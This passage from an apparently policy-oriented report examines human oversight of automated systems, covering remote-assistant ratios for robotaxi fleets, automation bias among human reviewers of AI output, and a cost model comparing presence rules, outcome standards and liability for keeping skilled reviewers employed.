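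Combining safety and job protection in one rule helps to build a coalition but makes the rule vulnerable later. If driverless trucks prove safer, the safety argument disappears, and supporters must defend the rule as a jobs program. Other states face similar disputes. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as companies move from testing to regular service.

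### Remote staff per driverless car

Robotaxi companies can mostly set their own ratio of remote assistants to cars. The assistants usually do not drive. They answer questions that a car's software sends when it cannot determine what to do, such as whether the car may pass a blocked lane.

In 2023 Cruise, then a leading American robotaxi company, had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Pony.ai, a Chinese company, expected to reach one for every 30 cars by the end of 2025, which its chief executive presented to investors as a cost saving in the *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025). By February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

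These figures do not form a single trend, because the companies count differently. Waymo counts parked cars in its fleet. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so if the cars average 20 miles an hour, only about 1,200 are on the road at once, or 17 per assistant. That is close to Cruise's ratio three years earlier. Pony.ai's report that its ratio improved from one quarter to the next is better evidence of change.

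China's guidelines are much stricter. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Officers must be trained, know the routes and be able to take control in an emergency. Buses need a driver or safety officer on board, and trucks need one "in principle." It is unclear how Pony.ai's target fits the guidelines. Its assistants may have a different job from the safety officers, or local authorities may not enforce the ratio. The guidelines were still a trial version in October 2025.

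At 20 miles an hour, Waymo's weekly mileage would take about 5,000 full-time human drivers. Keeping Waymo's 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time staff. China's one-in-three ratio, applied to the cars on the road, would require about 1,700, so even this seemingly strict ratio would make up for only a third of the driving jobs.

The law also doesn't necessarily keep those jobs in the country. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work abroad, including in the Philippines, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies. The United States has no federal standards for the training, location or number of remote assistants.

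How many cars a company can safely assign to each assistant depends on how often the cars need help. Cruise said people interacted with its cars about 4% of the time. At that rate, an assistant with 20 cars would be busy for up to 80% of a shift, and two or more cars would need help at once about 19% of the time if their problems were unrelated. A shared pool of assistants can handle these overlaps, but some problems affect many cars at once. Waymo later acknowledged that when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, its cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

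A regulator would need to know how often driverless cars require human help before it could choose a sensible ratio of remote staff to cars. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to disclose this.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

People who check a machine's work tend to trust it too much, a problem known as automation bias. In a 2023 experiment published in Radiology, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

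The experiment used no real AI, so its result does not depend on how good the models were in 2023. It suggests that skill helps a reviewer resist a wrong suggestion, but that even experts miss many errors. Errors were far more common in the experiment than they would be with a good system. With such a system, a reviewer might see hundreds of correct decisions before a wrong one, which probably makes it harder to stay alert.

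Reviewers also need enough time to assess each decision. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of software that flagged them. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor can't assess a medical claim in a second, so if the figure is right, the doctors did little more than sign the rejections. If one person reviewed 40 systems that each made 200 decisions a day, they would have about 3.6 seconds per decision in an eight-hour day.

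A reviewer also adds less as AI gets better. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 study and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI. When the AI was better, people often overruled it when it was right. For tasks that AI now does better than most professionals, a required reviewer could make decisions slightly worse while giving customers someone to hold responsible.

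Train conductors avoid part of this problem because, besides checking the engineer, they set hand brakes, separate cars and talk to emergency crews. The FRA listed eight safety functions that conductors perform and the railroads' automatic braking system does not. A person with a separate task is easier to justify than one who repeats the machine's work, and is more likely to stay alert.

Giving a person authority over AI-run work is harder than giving them a job title. Waymo's cars can reject a human assistant's advice, which is sensible if the assistant has misread a delayed picture, but it means that the person does not have the final word. The cars also do not always catch an assistant's mistakes. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information.

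In an office, a reviewer may be formally allowed to overrule AI but have little reason to do so. Approving takes a second and rarely causes trouble, while overriding requires an explanation and can slow the team. California's SB 947, which requires a person to corroborate dismissals that rely mainly on software, at least makes the reviewer look at other evidence. Regulators could also test reviewers by planting known errors in their work, as airports test luggage screeners with fake weapons. A reviewer who approves the planted errors needs more time or training, or is unsuited to the job.

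Skilled reviewers may become scarce. Most people learn to spot a bad insurance claim by handling claims for years, and firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually have nobody with that experience. A rule that requires competent reviewers gives firms some reason to keep training them, but each firm would rather hire people trained by another firm.

### Three ways to make firms employ capable people

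A presence rule requires a person but sets no standard for the result. An outcome standard sets a maximum rate of errors or accidents and lets the firm choose how to meet it. Liability makes the firm pay for the harm its errors cause. These three approaches give firms quite different reasons to employ someone good at the job.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors a year, each costing a customer €500. A reviewer paid €30,000 a year catches 100 of them, and a skilled one paid €60,000 catches 600.

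| | No reviewer | Cheap reviewer | Skilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach customers | 1,000 | 900 | 400 |
| Firm's cost if it pays for no errors | 0 | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| Firm's cost if it pays for one error in ten | €50,000 | €75,000 | €80,000 |
| Firm's cost if it pays for every error | €500,000 | €480,000 | €260,000 |

If the law requires only that a person be present, the firm hires the cheaper reviewer, because either one satisfies the law. Training requirements like those in the AI Act and the Chinese guidelines limit that choice, but only if someone checks the reviewer's qualifications and workload.

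Full liability leads the firm to hire the skilled reviewer. But customers often don't notice an error, can't prove it or don't think €500 is worth a lawsuit. If the firm pays for less than 20% of errors, its cheapest option is to have no reviewer. A presence rule removes that option, and the firm then prefers the skilled reviewer once it pays for more than 12% of errors. Liability and a presence rule therefore work better together than either does alone.

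An outcome standard of at most 500 errors would also require the skilled reviewer, unless the firm could improve its AI instead. Such a standard works only if someone can count the errors. Wrongly paid claims can be counted, but hiring mistakes are hard to count because nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have performed. The risk of rare disasters is also hard to measure, since a railroad could run one-person trains for years without a serious accident and still be taking too much risk. The train-crew rule deals with this by making two people the default and putting the burden of proof on a railroad that wants to use one.

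Neither liability nor an outcome standard protects the reviewer's job once AI improves. If the system makes only 100 errors a year, the skilled reviewer prevents 60 of them, which saves €30,000 but costs €60,000 in salary. A firm that pays for every error would drop the reviewer, and customers as a group would lose less by paying for the errors than by paying the salary. A presence rule would keep the reviewer at a net cost of €30,000 a year, which only the aims of preserving jobs or human influence could justify.
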